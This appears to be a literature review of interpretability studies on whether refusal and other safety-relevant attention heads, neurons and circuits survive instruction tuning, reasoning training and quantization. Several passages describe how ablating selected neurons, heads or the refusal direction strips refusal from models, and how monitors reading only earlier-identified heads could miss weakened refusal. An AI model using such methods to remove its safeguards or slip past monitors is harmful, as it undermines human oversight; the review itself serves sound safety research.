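They listed the ten heads that most favoured the prompt and the ten that most favoured memory. The head overlaps in the table are averages over the two lists. Qwen's average only just clears their threshold of 0.6 for "gating", and its memory list falls below it, with seven shared heads and an overlap of 0.54. For the longer passages, they made a single list of each model's ten most important heads. Qwen's list was identical before and after tuning, while Llama and Gemma each kept eight of ten.

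The heads also kept their roles. For each one, Pandere and colleagues calculated an index from its pull towards each answer:

S = (prompt pull − memory pull) / (|prompt pull| + |memory pull|)

The index runs from −1 for a pure memory head to 1 for a pure prompt head. A head with a prompt pull of 3 and a memory pull of 1 has an index of 0.5. Only two or three heads in each family changed sign, and the average index moved by less than 0.05.

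However, the index doesn't measure overall strength. If both pulls double, from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, it stays at 0.5. Pandere and colleagues attribute the change in behaviour to the same heads acting with different strength, but they report the heads' rankings and roles, not the size of each head's pull before and after. Their data fit that explanation but don't rule out a contribution from other components, such as the MLP blocks.

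### Testing the heads by intervention

The intervention tests give better evidence that the heads matter in both versions. Pandere and colleagues amplified the top five heads of each kind, replaced their activations with the average, or set them to zero. That made six interventions on each of six models. They predicted beforehand whether each would make the model follow the prompt more or less often, and all 36 predictions were right.

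They put the probability of this happening by chance at about 2⁻³⁶, or 1 in 70 billion, which treats the 36 results as independent coin tosses. The results aren't independent, because averaging and zeroing the same heads will usually push behaviour the same way. Counting only one result for each set of heads in each model would leave 12 results and a probability of about 1 in 4,000, which is still strong evidence.

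Suppressing the five selected prompt heads lowered the rate of following the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 in the tuned ones. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed it by 3 points or less on average, and in all six models, none of ten random sets produced as large a drop as the prompt heads. Suppressing the memory heads had a smaller effect, which in both versions of Llama was within the range of the random sets.

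Part of the difference between base and tuned models comes from the floor effect described earlier. As a share of the starting rate, the reduction was 46% in the base Llama and 38% in the tuned one, and 64% in the base Qwen and 55% in the tuned one. The selected heads may therefore account for slightly less of the behaviour after tuning in these two families.

Tuning shifted the median layer of the important heads by at most two layers, and most of these heads stayed in the upper half of the network. Pandere and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 finding by Xuansheng Wu and colleagues that instruction tuning makes most of its changes in the lower and middle layers. Both findings can be true, because changes in the lower layers alter the inputs to the upper heads, which can then act differently with little change to their own weights, as in the hybrid model.

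### Connections and transfer

Connections between components overlapped less than heads did. The two versions shared 38 of their 50 strongest connections in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that Llama's connections persisted and call the results for Gemma and Qwen ambiguous. These conclusions depend on how many connections are compared, since the overlap was 0.67 in every family for the top ten but only 0.35 to 0.47 for the top thousand.

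Some of this difference may be search noise. Méloux and colleagues used the same scoring method, EAP-IG, and found an average overlap of 0.56 when they repeated the search on the same unchanged model with resampled prompts. They used different models and tasks, but their figure is close to those for Llama and Gemma. Only Qwen's wiring appears to have changed more. Pandere and colleagues calculated the overlap that random lists would produce, but not the overlap between repeated searches of one model.

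They did not test their expectation that tools built on base models would transfer to the tuned versions. Their evidence supports one requirement for transfer, that such a tool would act on the right heads. It is less informative about whether the tool's settings would still suit heads that act more strongly or weakly after tuning. Deployed chat models also normally run with a chat template, which these prompts left out.

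The link to prompt injection is even weaker. Pandere and colleagues describe short unsupported falsehoods as a common injection pattern, and suggest that tuning helps against those but not against fluent false passages. But their prompts contain false facts rather than instructions, and the heads that determine which fact the model accepts may not be the ones whose attention shifts to an injected command.

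### Entity tracking, arithmetic and anchoring

Earlier studies of fine-tuning also found stable heads. The entity-tracking circuit that Prakash and colleagues studied kept its original heads and gained others. Pandere and colleagues cite a study of arithmetic by Xu Wang and colleagues (2025) in which the important components stayed the same while the connections between them changed. Neither task involves refusal, but the results suggest that the pattern is not limited to conflicts between prompt and memory.

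Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found in either the base or the instruction-tuned version of a model works in the other. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. They took 100 numerical questions, each with nine possible answers, and put a sentence before each that mentioned a slot machine and a low or high number. They used EAP-IG to find the connections that carried the number's influence in each version of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

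The top 5% of connections in the base and tuned versions had a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 to 0.49, so the two circuits shared about 65% of their connections. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66 to 71%. By this measure, tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one.

But circuits with similar overlap did not always work equally well. To test a circuit, Owusu and colleagues ran the model on a prompt without the number, kept the activations in the circuit, and replaced all others with activations from the prompt that had the number. The score is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the circuit preserves. Low-number and high-number circuits were nearly interchangeable within each model. High-number circuits also transferred fairly well between versions, but low-number circuits often did not. In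 the base Qwen model, the base model's own low-number circuit scored 0.92 and the tuned model's scored 0.29. In the tuned Llama model, the tuned model's own circuit scored 0.41 and the base model's scored 0.17.

Two circuits can therefore share about two-thirds of their connections and still differ sharply in what they do. Owusu and colleagues also found that circuits chosen by connection reproduced the effect much better than those chosen by component. For a behaviour like this one, the list of heads could stay stable and miss much of what tuning had changed. They advise rechecking interventions after post-training, which is more cautious than inferring that base-model tools should transfer.

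### Refusal neurons in base and tuned models

The main evidence against persistence comes from neurons, the units inside MLP blocks. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) ran harmful and harmless prompts through a model and recorded each neuron's average activation at the last token. They selected the neurons whose averages differed most between the two sets.

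These neurons strongly affected refusal in tuned models. Setting the top 0.1% to zero lowered the share of harmful requests refused from 86% to 18% in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among eight models, the effect was smallest in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the share fell from 90% to 58%.

For two small models, Herring and colleagues compared the top 200 neurons before and after tuning:

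| Prompts compared | Shared neurons, Llama-3.2-1B | Shared neurons, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 17 (8.5%) | 28 (14%) |
| Capital cities | 29 (14.5%) | 58 (29%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 39 (19.5%) | 24 (12%) |

The Jaccard overlaps behind these figures range from 0.04 to 0.17. The neurons' distribution across layers changed much less. Before tuning, 82% of the neurons that separated harmful from harmless requests in Llama were in the last three layers, and after tuning 87% were. In Qwen, the share fell from 73% to 58%. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning replaces individual neurons but preserves their general concentration in late layers.

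The overlap for refusal is low but well above chance. The last three layers of Llama-3.2-1B contain 24,576 MLP neurons, so random lists equally concentrated in those layers would share about one neuron, whereas the actual lists share 17.

It is harder to tell how much tuning contributed to the turnover. Herring and colleagues did not report how much the list varies within one model, and they apparently used only eight prompts of each kind for these comparisons. The lists for capital cities and grammar changed about as much as the list for refusal. Instruction tuning could have altered the late neurons across many tasks, or the method could produce an unstable list whenever it picks 200 neurons from more than 100,000. Repeating the selection on the same model with a second set of prompts would help separate these explanations.

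Herring and colleagues also argue that the neurons changed function, because suppressing them in base models altered the content of the text without changing refusal. But most base models refused so seldom that there was little refusal to remove. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 35% of harmful requests before tuning, and suppressing the selected neurons reduced this to 21%, so the neurons may already have had some influence on refusal in that model.

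### How heads can persist while neurons and wiring change

Llama-3.2-1B has 512 attention heads and more than 130,000 MLP neurons, which are much smaller. A head can change its computation in many ways and still be one of the ten most important, but small changes in activation can reorder thousands of neurons with similar scores. Training could therefore disturb heads and neurons to a similar degree and still leave high overlap among the top heads and low overlap among the top neurons.

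Tuning can change a head's connections to later neurons without changing the head itself. Suppose a head writes the vector (2, 1) and a later neuron has input weights (1, 0), so the neuron receives 2. If tuning changes those weights to (0, 1), the neuron receives 1, and the connection is half as strong even though the head's output is the same. Tuning that changes many neurons this way can redirect the head's information to different parts of the model while the head still collects it from the same tokens.

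This could happen with refusal. A head that detects harmful content in the base model could keep doing so, while safety tuning changes which later components use its output to produce a refusal. The hybrid model fits this account because it refused with the base model's attention weights and the retrained MLP blocks.

However, the evidence that heads are stable and neurons are unstable comes from different studies. Pandere and colleagues chose heads by their estimated effect on an answer, while Herring and colleagues chose neurons by how much their activations differed. The studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. A fair test would use one scoring method to rank heads, neurons and connections by their importance to refusal in one pair of models, and would repeat the search on each version.

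### Different training objectives

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the way developers teach refusal changes the parts that carry it out. This is the work by Nguyen and colleagues that Tsatsos cites for a distinct refusal mechanism. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
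- Reasoning-augmented SFT adds a written chain of reasoning before each answer.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

They then replaced each component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one, and measured how much of the difference in refusal score between the two prompts this removed. A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it removed the whole difference. A negative value means the component had been lowering the refusal score. The table shows where the main effects were. MLP blocks are numbered by layer.

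| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 30.25 (−0.33) | MLP block 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects in all tested components | MLP blocks 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Similar effects in all tested components |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP blocks in the top layers | MLP block 31 (−0.36) | MLP block 32 (+0.48) |

The training objective affected which components mattered most. In all three models, the refusal directions learned through SFT and ORPO were also closer to each other than to the one learned with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning produces a different kind of refusal circuit.

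However, one Llama head fits the view that the same heads stay important. Head 30.25 worked against refusal under all three objectives, though its effect was less than half as strong under ORPO (−0.15) as under SFT (−0.33), and was −0.20 with reasoning. A list of important heads could still include it in all three models, even though MLP blocks had become more important in two of them.

Nguyen and colleagues examined heads and MLP blocks only in the five layers with the largest effects. These were late in the network, so the search also left out the layers where Zhou's most important head was found. Nguyen and colleagues expected early layers to reflect ideas of harm learned in pre-training. An early head like 2.26 could have kept its role under all three objectives without appearing in their results. Pre-training may supply the parts that detect harm, and the training objective may determine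 how later parts turn detection into refusal.

Three features of the study make small differences hard to interpret:

- The training data were not fully matched. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts from one collection, while the other two methods used 4,000 prompts from that collection and 16,000 harmless ones.
- Nguyen and colleagues compared objectives without showing how much two runs with the same objective would differ.
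- Resampling the prompts gave rank correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39 for Gemma's SFT and ORPO components, compared with 0.93 for its reasoning version. Components with nearly equal effects change places easily, so a different order in those two models means little.

### Training refusal to use more heads

Developers can also deliberately change how concentrated refusal is among attention heads. Huang and colleagues did this with the training described earlier, which they call Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD). It turns each head off half of the time and doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the expected total the same.

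Training with dropout favours solutions in which many heads contribute to refusal. Suppose a refusal needs a total signal of about 4. If one head supplies all of it, dropout produces a signal of 8 half the time and 0 the other half. If eight heads supply 0.5 each, the average is still 4, but the signal vanishes only once in 256 times. Huang and colleagues applied dropout in every layer, so they did not have to choose the heads in advance.

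On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, refusal rates after retraining rose from 79% to 81% in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models, so the models did not become more robust simply by refusing everything. Scores on general tests also changed little. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3 dropped from 65.0% to 63.8%, and Qwen2 stayed at about 70%.

It is unclear how much of the change in concentration comes from the dropout itself, because Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models with the originals, not with models given the same extra training without dropout. They also recalculated the refusal direction and re-ranked the heads for each retrained model, but did not report how many of the original top heads remained on the new list. The original heads may contribute as much to refusal as before, with other heads now contributing too, or they may contribute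 less. A monitor that reads the original heads could keep working in the first case but lose some of its signal in the second.

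## Training models to reason

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Instruction tuning mostly leaves important heads in place, but learning to reason changes a model's output much more, and it could make new heads important as well as adjust existing ones. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics. The two main studies of refusal heads in reasoning models start from models that could already reason.

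Two training methods matter here. For reasoning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses worked solutions as its examples, usually ones that a stronger reasoning model wrote. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, scores several of the model's own answers to one question, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. An answer with reward R gets the weight

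A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If GRPO samples five answers and gives the one correct answer a reward of 1 and the others −1, the correct answer gets a weight of +1.79 and each wrong one gets −0.45. GRPO therefore reinforces answers the model can already produce, while SFT pushes the model towards text from other sources. That is one reason to expect SFT to change more heads.

### Heads that appear during training

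In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on a large set of maths problems, once with SFT and once with GRPO. Every 100 training steps, they used EAP-IG to identify the model's circuit for competition problems. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's. They also examined a distilled model of the same size from DeepSeek.

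The original circuit for AIME, a US school competition, had 56 heads. SFT added 34 heads and distillation 32, while GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. About half of the SFT heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the final checkpoint. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Some of this difference may come from step size, because the learning rate for SFT was 40 times that of the main GRPO run.

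The contrast between SFT and GRPO was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Heads again accumulated during SFT, but in early and middle layers, whereas in Qwen they were mostly in middle and late layers. Heads again appeared and disappeared during GRPO, but after step 500 there were many more of them, and their distribution was closer to that of the SFT heads. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama started with weaker maths skills and so had more to learn. If so, the number of heads that GRPO adds depends partly on the starting model.

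### Whether the new heads are new

Park and colleagues included only connections that scored above a fixed cut-off in each circuit, so they count a head as emergent even if it was already in the model and training only pushed its connections above the cut-off.

The prompts also differed between the models. For the original model, the normal prompt in EAP-IG contained that model's own style of answer, and the altered prompt contained the reasoning model's style. For the trained model, Park and colleagues swapped the two. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of training and prompt text. Their results show that the text matters. Qwen3-8B can reason or answer directly with the same weights, and its circuit included many more heads when reasoning was turned off.

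Park and colleagues compared the distilled model with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) lists the distilled model's parent as the plain Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Some of the 32 new heads could therefore reflect the instruction tuning that only the comparison model received. About two-thirds of the original heads stayed in the distilled model's circuit. If that share applies to the 56-head AIME circuit, the Jaccard overlap is about 37/88, or 0.42, which Pandere and colleagues would class as undecided between gating and rewiring.

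Ablation should show whether the new heads matter. Park and colleagues set groups of about five to ten heads to zero in two distilled models and measured the percentage of problems the models solved on AIME and the easier AMC.

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024, 1.5B | AMC, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | AMC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New after distillation | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
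| Only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a general-knowledge circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the new heads lowered both scores, but the drop on AIME amounted to one problem out of 30. On AMC, removing heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit lowered the score more than removing the new ones. In the larger model, the AIME score rose whichever group was removed. Membership in these circuits is therefore a poor guide to what a head contributes.

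Removing the SFT heads had a much larger effect, cutting the scores on three maths benchmarks to almost zero. But the scores before ablation (13.3% on AIME and 38.5% on AMC) match those of the original Qwen model, so Park and colleagues appear to have removed the heads from the model as it was before SFT. If so, the heads were already essential and SFT did not create them. The drop may also reflect general damage to the model, since removing its general-knowledge heads also cut its AMC score to 3.4%. In a small pilot on the distilled 1.5B model, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. Removing either new or original heads this way lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%.

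### Reinforcement learning through existing heads

A more direct before-and-after test supports reweighting. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters while reasoning was turned off. In this mode, the software adds an empty reasoning block to the prompt. The 8B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 17% to 43%, largely because it went back to behaving as it did with reasoning on.

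In the models before this training, about 90% of heads gave the empty block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it 10% or more. In the 8B model, blocking attention to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attended to it most moved the model's internal state 78% of the way towards reasoning mode, measured along the direction that separates the two modes. The same intervention on random heads moved it 3% of the way.

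They then took single heads' outputs from the GRPO-trained model and inserted them into the original. Head 19 in layer 18 (counting from 1) reproduced 44% of the shift GRPO had caused in the 8B model and 37% in the 4B model. At all three sizes, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that had attended most to the block before training. GRPO therefore worked largely through heads that already controlled the mode. But a head's output also depends on earlier layers, so the test does not show that the head's own weights changed.

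*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that many of the heads that matter for reinforcement learning can be identified in advance. Training only the half of the heads with the largest initial gradients often matched or beat training the whole model, while training the other half usually did worse. However, half of all heads is far too many for a monitor.

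Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning on science questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The SFT model's circuit kept about 52% of the heads in the original model's circuit, and the circuit after further reinforcement learning kept 68%. Each circuit contained about half of the model's 576 heads, so considerable overlap would be expected by chance. On average, 265 randomly chosen heads, the number in the SFT circuit, would include 46% of the original circuit's heads, and 296, the number in the reinforcement-learning circuit, would include 51%. The SFT result is therefore only slightly better than chance. The reinforcement-learning model started from the SFT model, so either it regained heads that SFT had displaced or the circuit search was noisy. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report how much the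 results vary when the search is repeated on the same model.

Results for other parts of the model are also mixed. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that SFT added many features and suppressed others, while reinforcement learning left most of the base model's features intact. But *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) found that, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning training broadly reorganized how activations change over a chain of thought. Both could be true if the trained model uses the same components in a different order.

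### Heads that suppress refusal at the end of reasoning

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* covers ten reasoning models, half trained by reinforcement learning and half by distillation. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream at the final token before the answer, to predict whether the model would refuse. The probe's output is a refusal score:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

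where h is the residual stream, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability. On held-out examples, the probe was right more than 95% of the time.

They then applied the probe to every token of the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score on harmful requests rose to a plateau about as high as in well-aligned models, then fell sharply over the last few tokens, where the model ends its reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. The plateau is less certain than the drop because they had trained the probe only on final tokens.

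To find the heads responsible, the researchers passed each head's output at the point of the drop through the probe without σ. Unlike the ranking by Huang and colleagues, this keeps the sign, so it separates heads that promote refusal from heads that suppress it. It misses heads that act only through later components. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly suppressed refusal. Removing only 3% of heads, or about 31 in an 8B Llama model, produced the fall in harmful answers to below 10% mentioned earlier. Disabling 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the text collapse.

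Because ablation can harm other abilities, the researchers proposed a fine-tuning method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, which selects the safety-training examples with the largest gaps between the plateau and the final score. Training on 700 of about 40,000 examples reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from 32% to 5% in DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model and from 31% to 3% in its distilled 7B Qwen model. Training on the full set reduced it to 2.5% and 1%, respectively. The researchers did not report tracing the heads again afterwards, so the suppression heads may have changed, or other components may now outweigh them.

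They also traced the heads only in finished reasoning models, so the study shows what these heads do in the final model, not that reasoning training created them. Researchers could compare the distilled 8B model with its parent, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* lists as Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model. The parent does not normally write the tokens that close a chain of thought, so researchers would have to give both models the same finished reasoning and measure each head at the same position.

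### Heads that read the empty reasoning span

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that Qwen3 models gave harmful answers more often with reasoning on. Reasoning raised the rate from 15% to 23% in the 4B model and from 8% to 23% in the 32B model. The researchers then looked for attention heads in the 4B model that might explain the difference.

They gave the model harmful requests with reasoning on and off, and recorded where each head attended most when the model produced its first token. With reasoning on, certain heads attended most to the word that introduces the model's turn. With reasoning off, the same heads attended most to the empty span between the reasoning markers. These heads were mostly in lower layers. Ablating them weakened the refusal signal at that span, as measured by a probe, more than ablating the same number of random heads in each layer.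 The probe score does not show how many refusals turned into harmful answers.

It is also unclear whether these heads respond to harm. Yan and colleagues selected them by comparing modes on harmful requests only, so a head that attends to the empty span on every request would also have been selected. Zhu and colleagues found heads in the same model that keep it in non-reasoning mode by attending to that span. Yan's heads could support refusal indirectly in the same way, by preventing the model from reasoning its way to compliance. But the strongest heads in Zhu's test were in layers 17 to 20, so the two groups may be different.

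Yan and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which raised its rate of harmful answers by 8.7 percentage points. Among the heads that switched most often, the share of requests that triggered the switch fell by only 0.8%, but the average refusal score at the empty span in the layers after the 22nd fell by 44%, from 0.336 to 0.188. The heads still attended to the same place while the refusal signal there weakened, so a monitor that tracked only their attention would have missed the change.

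The weakening may have come from the MLP blocks. Yan and colleagues identified neurons tied to refusal and found that maths training affected them more than it affected random neurons. Setting the refusal neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13 points on average and lowered maths accuracy by 18 points, so safety and reasoning appear to share some neurons.

Like the work on suppression heads, the study by Yan and colleagues shows that the heads play a role in a model that had already learned to reason, in this case Qwen3-4B. In the GSM8K test, the heads' attention persisted through a modest amount of further training, but they did not report ablating the heads again after that training.

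### Why an older list can be incomplete

A list of safety-relevant heads made before reasoning training could miss heads that matter afterward, even if every head on it keeps its role. The searches described earlier mostly score heads at the end of the prompt, where an ordinary chat model starts its answer. A reasoning model may decide whether to refuse much later, at the end of its chain of thought, and those searches never test heads at that point.

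Suppose the old heads add 4 to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the score is above zero. After reasoning training, they still add 4, but other heads subtract 5 at the end of the reasoning. The score is now −1, so the model complies. A monitor that reads only the old heads would still show a strong refusal signal.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on its chain of thought. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals in DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model by changing its activations. This worked in 39% of cases when they kept the original chain of thought, in 70% when they removed it, and in 94% when the model wrote a new one under the intervention. After they stopped intervening, the new text alone preserved 48% of the effect. An ordinary refusal test includes no such text, so an earlier search could easily have given low scores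 to any heads that carry this influence from the reasoning to the answer.

A developer who adds reasoning to a model therefore needs to search for safety-relevant heads again, using harmful requests and complete chains of thought, and score heads both at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning. If users can turn reasoning off, the developer also needs to search with it off.

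## Quantization

Developers quantize a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits, to save memory and often to make it run faster. Every head keeps its layer and index. Quantization usually happens after training, in which case no further learning can move a role from one head to another. But every head's activity shifts a little because the numbers it works with have changed. The studies below measured neurons, learned features, retrieval heads, refusal directions and refusals, but none ranked safety heads before and after quantization.

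### What rounding changes

The simplest method takes a group of weights, chooses a step size s, and replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of s:

ŵ = s × round(w / s), with s = (largest |w| in the group) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where b is the number of bits. At 4 bits, for example, the weights 0.70, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.04 have a step of 0.70/7 = 0.10 and become 0.70, 0.30, −0.10 and 0. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and 0.33 becomes 0.331. More careful methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose the rounded values or the scaling.

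Activation quantization rounds the vectors that a model computes as it runs, so the rounding step depends on the input. If the largest magnitude in a token's vector is 7, the 4-bit step is 1, and every value smaller than 0.5 in magnitude becomes zero. Some methods first rotate the vector to spread outliers over all its coordinates. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) measured the effect of rotation at the input to the last matrix of the MLP blocks. At 4 bits, 93 to 98% of the values rounded to zero without rotation, compared with 19 to 22% after a full rotation.

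Rounding introduces errors into a head's own calculations, and the residual stream it reads also carries errors from earlier layers. The effect on attention depends on how far apart the tokens' scores are. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets 98.2% of the attention, and an error that lowers its score by 0.2 only reduces its share to 97.8%. With scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the same error cuts the first token's share from 52.5% to 47.5%, so the second token gets more attention.

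### Neurons and features

Quantization has little effect on simple neuron counts, such as the number of "dead" neurons, whose activation stays close to zero across a whole dataset. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the first layer of Phi-2, 21.51% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 21.52% at 8 bits and 21.46% at 4 bits.

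The number of "salient" neurons, which contribute most to the model's answers, was less stable. At 4 bits, the changes ranged from a 25% fall in Mistral-7B to a 14% rise in Phi-2. Singh and Sajjad saw no change drastic enough to discourage quantization. However, they compared totals, which can be equal even if the neurons differ, so the counts are weak evidence that particular neurons kept their roles.

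*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tracked individual features using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, many of them tied to a recognisable concept. Duan trained the SAE on the full-precision model, applied it to activations from the original and quantized versions on the same text, and correlated each feature's activity between the two. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

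The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a rise means worse predictions.

| Bits per weight | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

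Quantization degrades features well before it eliminates them. At 6 bits, almost half the features had degraded, but none had fallen below the damage threshold. At 7 bits, perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the features degraded, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the change. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. A safety head that writes a strong signal might also be robust, but Duan measured residual-stream features, not heads.

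The 4-bit row probably overstates the damage in a well-made 4-bit model. Duan used the simplest rounding, and perplexity rose by 46%. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu applied a rotation to the same model and then quantized its weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, perplexity rose by only about 2%. The two 4-bit models are clearly not equivalent, but the smaller rise doesn't show that the features survived, because damage to features doesn't always raise perplexity.

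### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

Very low precision causes a different kind of failure. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) quantized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and tested its recall of facts. At 4 bits, the right answer usually stayed among the model's top few candidates even when it no longer came first. At 2 bits, its rank fell into the thousands.

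To find out why, they took facts that the original model recalled but the 4-bit model got wrong, and inserted the original model's activations into the quantized one. In the 4-bit model, restoring an early-layer activation at the last token of the subject's name brought back much of the right answer's probability. Later layers could still use the information once it was accurate. In the 2-bit model, the same repair had little effect because the later layers no longer passed the information on.

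Attention followed the same pattern. At 4 bits it was only slightly more spread out than in the original model, but at 2 bits it was diffuse in every layer, and at the subject's last token it had shifted to different places. Zhou, Cao and colleagues call the 4-bit failure "signal degradation" and the 2-bit failure "computation collapse". They averaged the spread of attention over all heads, so a few heads could have changed sharply at 4 bits without changing the average much.

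### Protecting retrieval heads

Sathyanarayanan and Xu examined individual retrieval heads, which help a model find information given earlier in a text. They used three models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and rotated 4-bit activations. The models received 16 pairs of random tokens and had to produce the partner of one token. Sathyanarayanan and Xu ranked the heads by attribution, an estimate of how much restoring a head's full-precision output would help the model answer correctly.

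Restoring the outputs of the top 30 heads together recovered 59 to 74% of the right answer's lost log-probability. Restoring heads one at a time did almost nothing, and at most two of the 12 highest-ranked heads in each model helped. The damage came from small errors in many heads at once.

They then kept the top 30 heads at 8-bit activations and left the rest of the model at 4 bits. For comparison, they kept 30 random heads at 8 bits instead. The table shows the change in retrieval accuracy, in percentage points, for the top heads and then the random ones. Clipping cuts off the largest activations so that the quantization step can be smaller.

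| Model | No clipping | Tuned clipping | Tuned clipping, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.4 / +0.8 | +0.3 / +0.5 | +3.6 / +1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.0 / +0.2 | +1.7 / −2.0 | +3.9 / −2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.8 / −0.2 | +1.2 / −1.4 | +2.0 / +0.6 |

Protecting the top heads worked better than protecting random ones in eight of the nine comparisons, but the benefit was small. Without clipping, quantization lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points, and protecting the top heads recovered between a fifth and a third of that loss. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the smallest gains could be noise. Protecting more heads did not reliably increase the gain. In Qwen3-1.7B without clipping, the gain was 5.4 points with the top 10 heads protected and only 4.0 with the top 30. On ordinary question answering, protecting the top 30 changed scores by −0.9 to +1.5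 points, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero.

This test does not show whether quantization changed the ranking of heads, because Sathyanarayanan and Xu calculated attribution only at the quantized model's activations. In another experiment, which is more informative about persistence, they chose the 30 heads that attended most to the answer in the full-precision Qwen3-4B and doubled those heads' outputs in both that model and its 4-bit version. Retrieval accuracy rose from 52% to 61% in the full-precision model and from 42% to 54% in the 4-bit one. Heads identified before quantization therefore still supported retrieval afterwards, and strengthening them had a similar effect.

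### The refusal direction after quantization and pruning

The closest evidence on refusal concerns its direction in the residual stream rather than the heads that write to it. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) recalculated this direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compared quantization with pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero.

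In all four quantized models, the best refusal direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model, and its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.99 to 0.996. In four of the five pruned models, the layer, the token position or both changed, and the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Pruning changed the direction but did not replace the mechanism, since a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. Removing that direction made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

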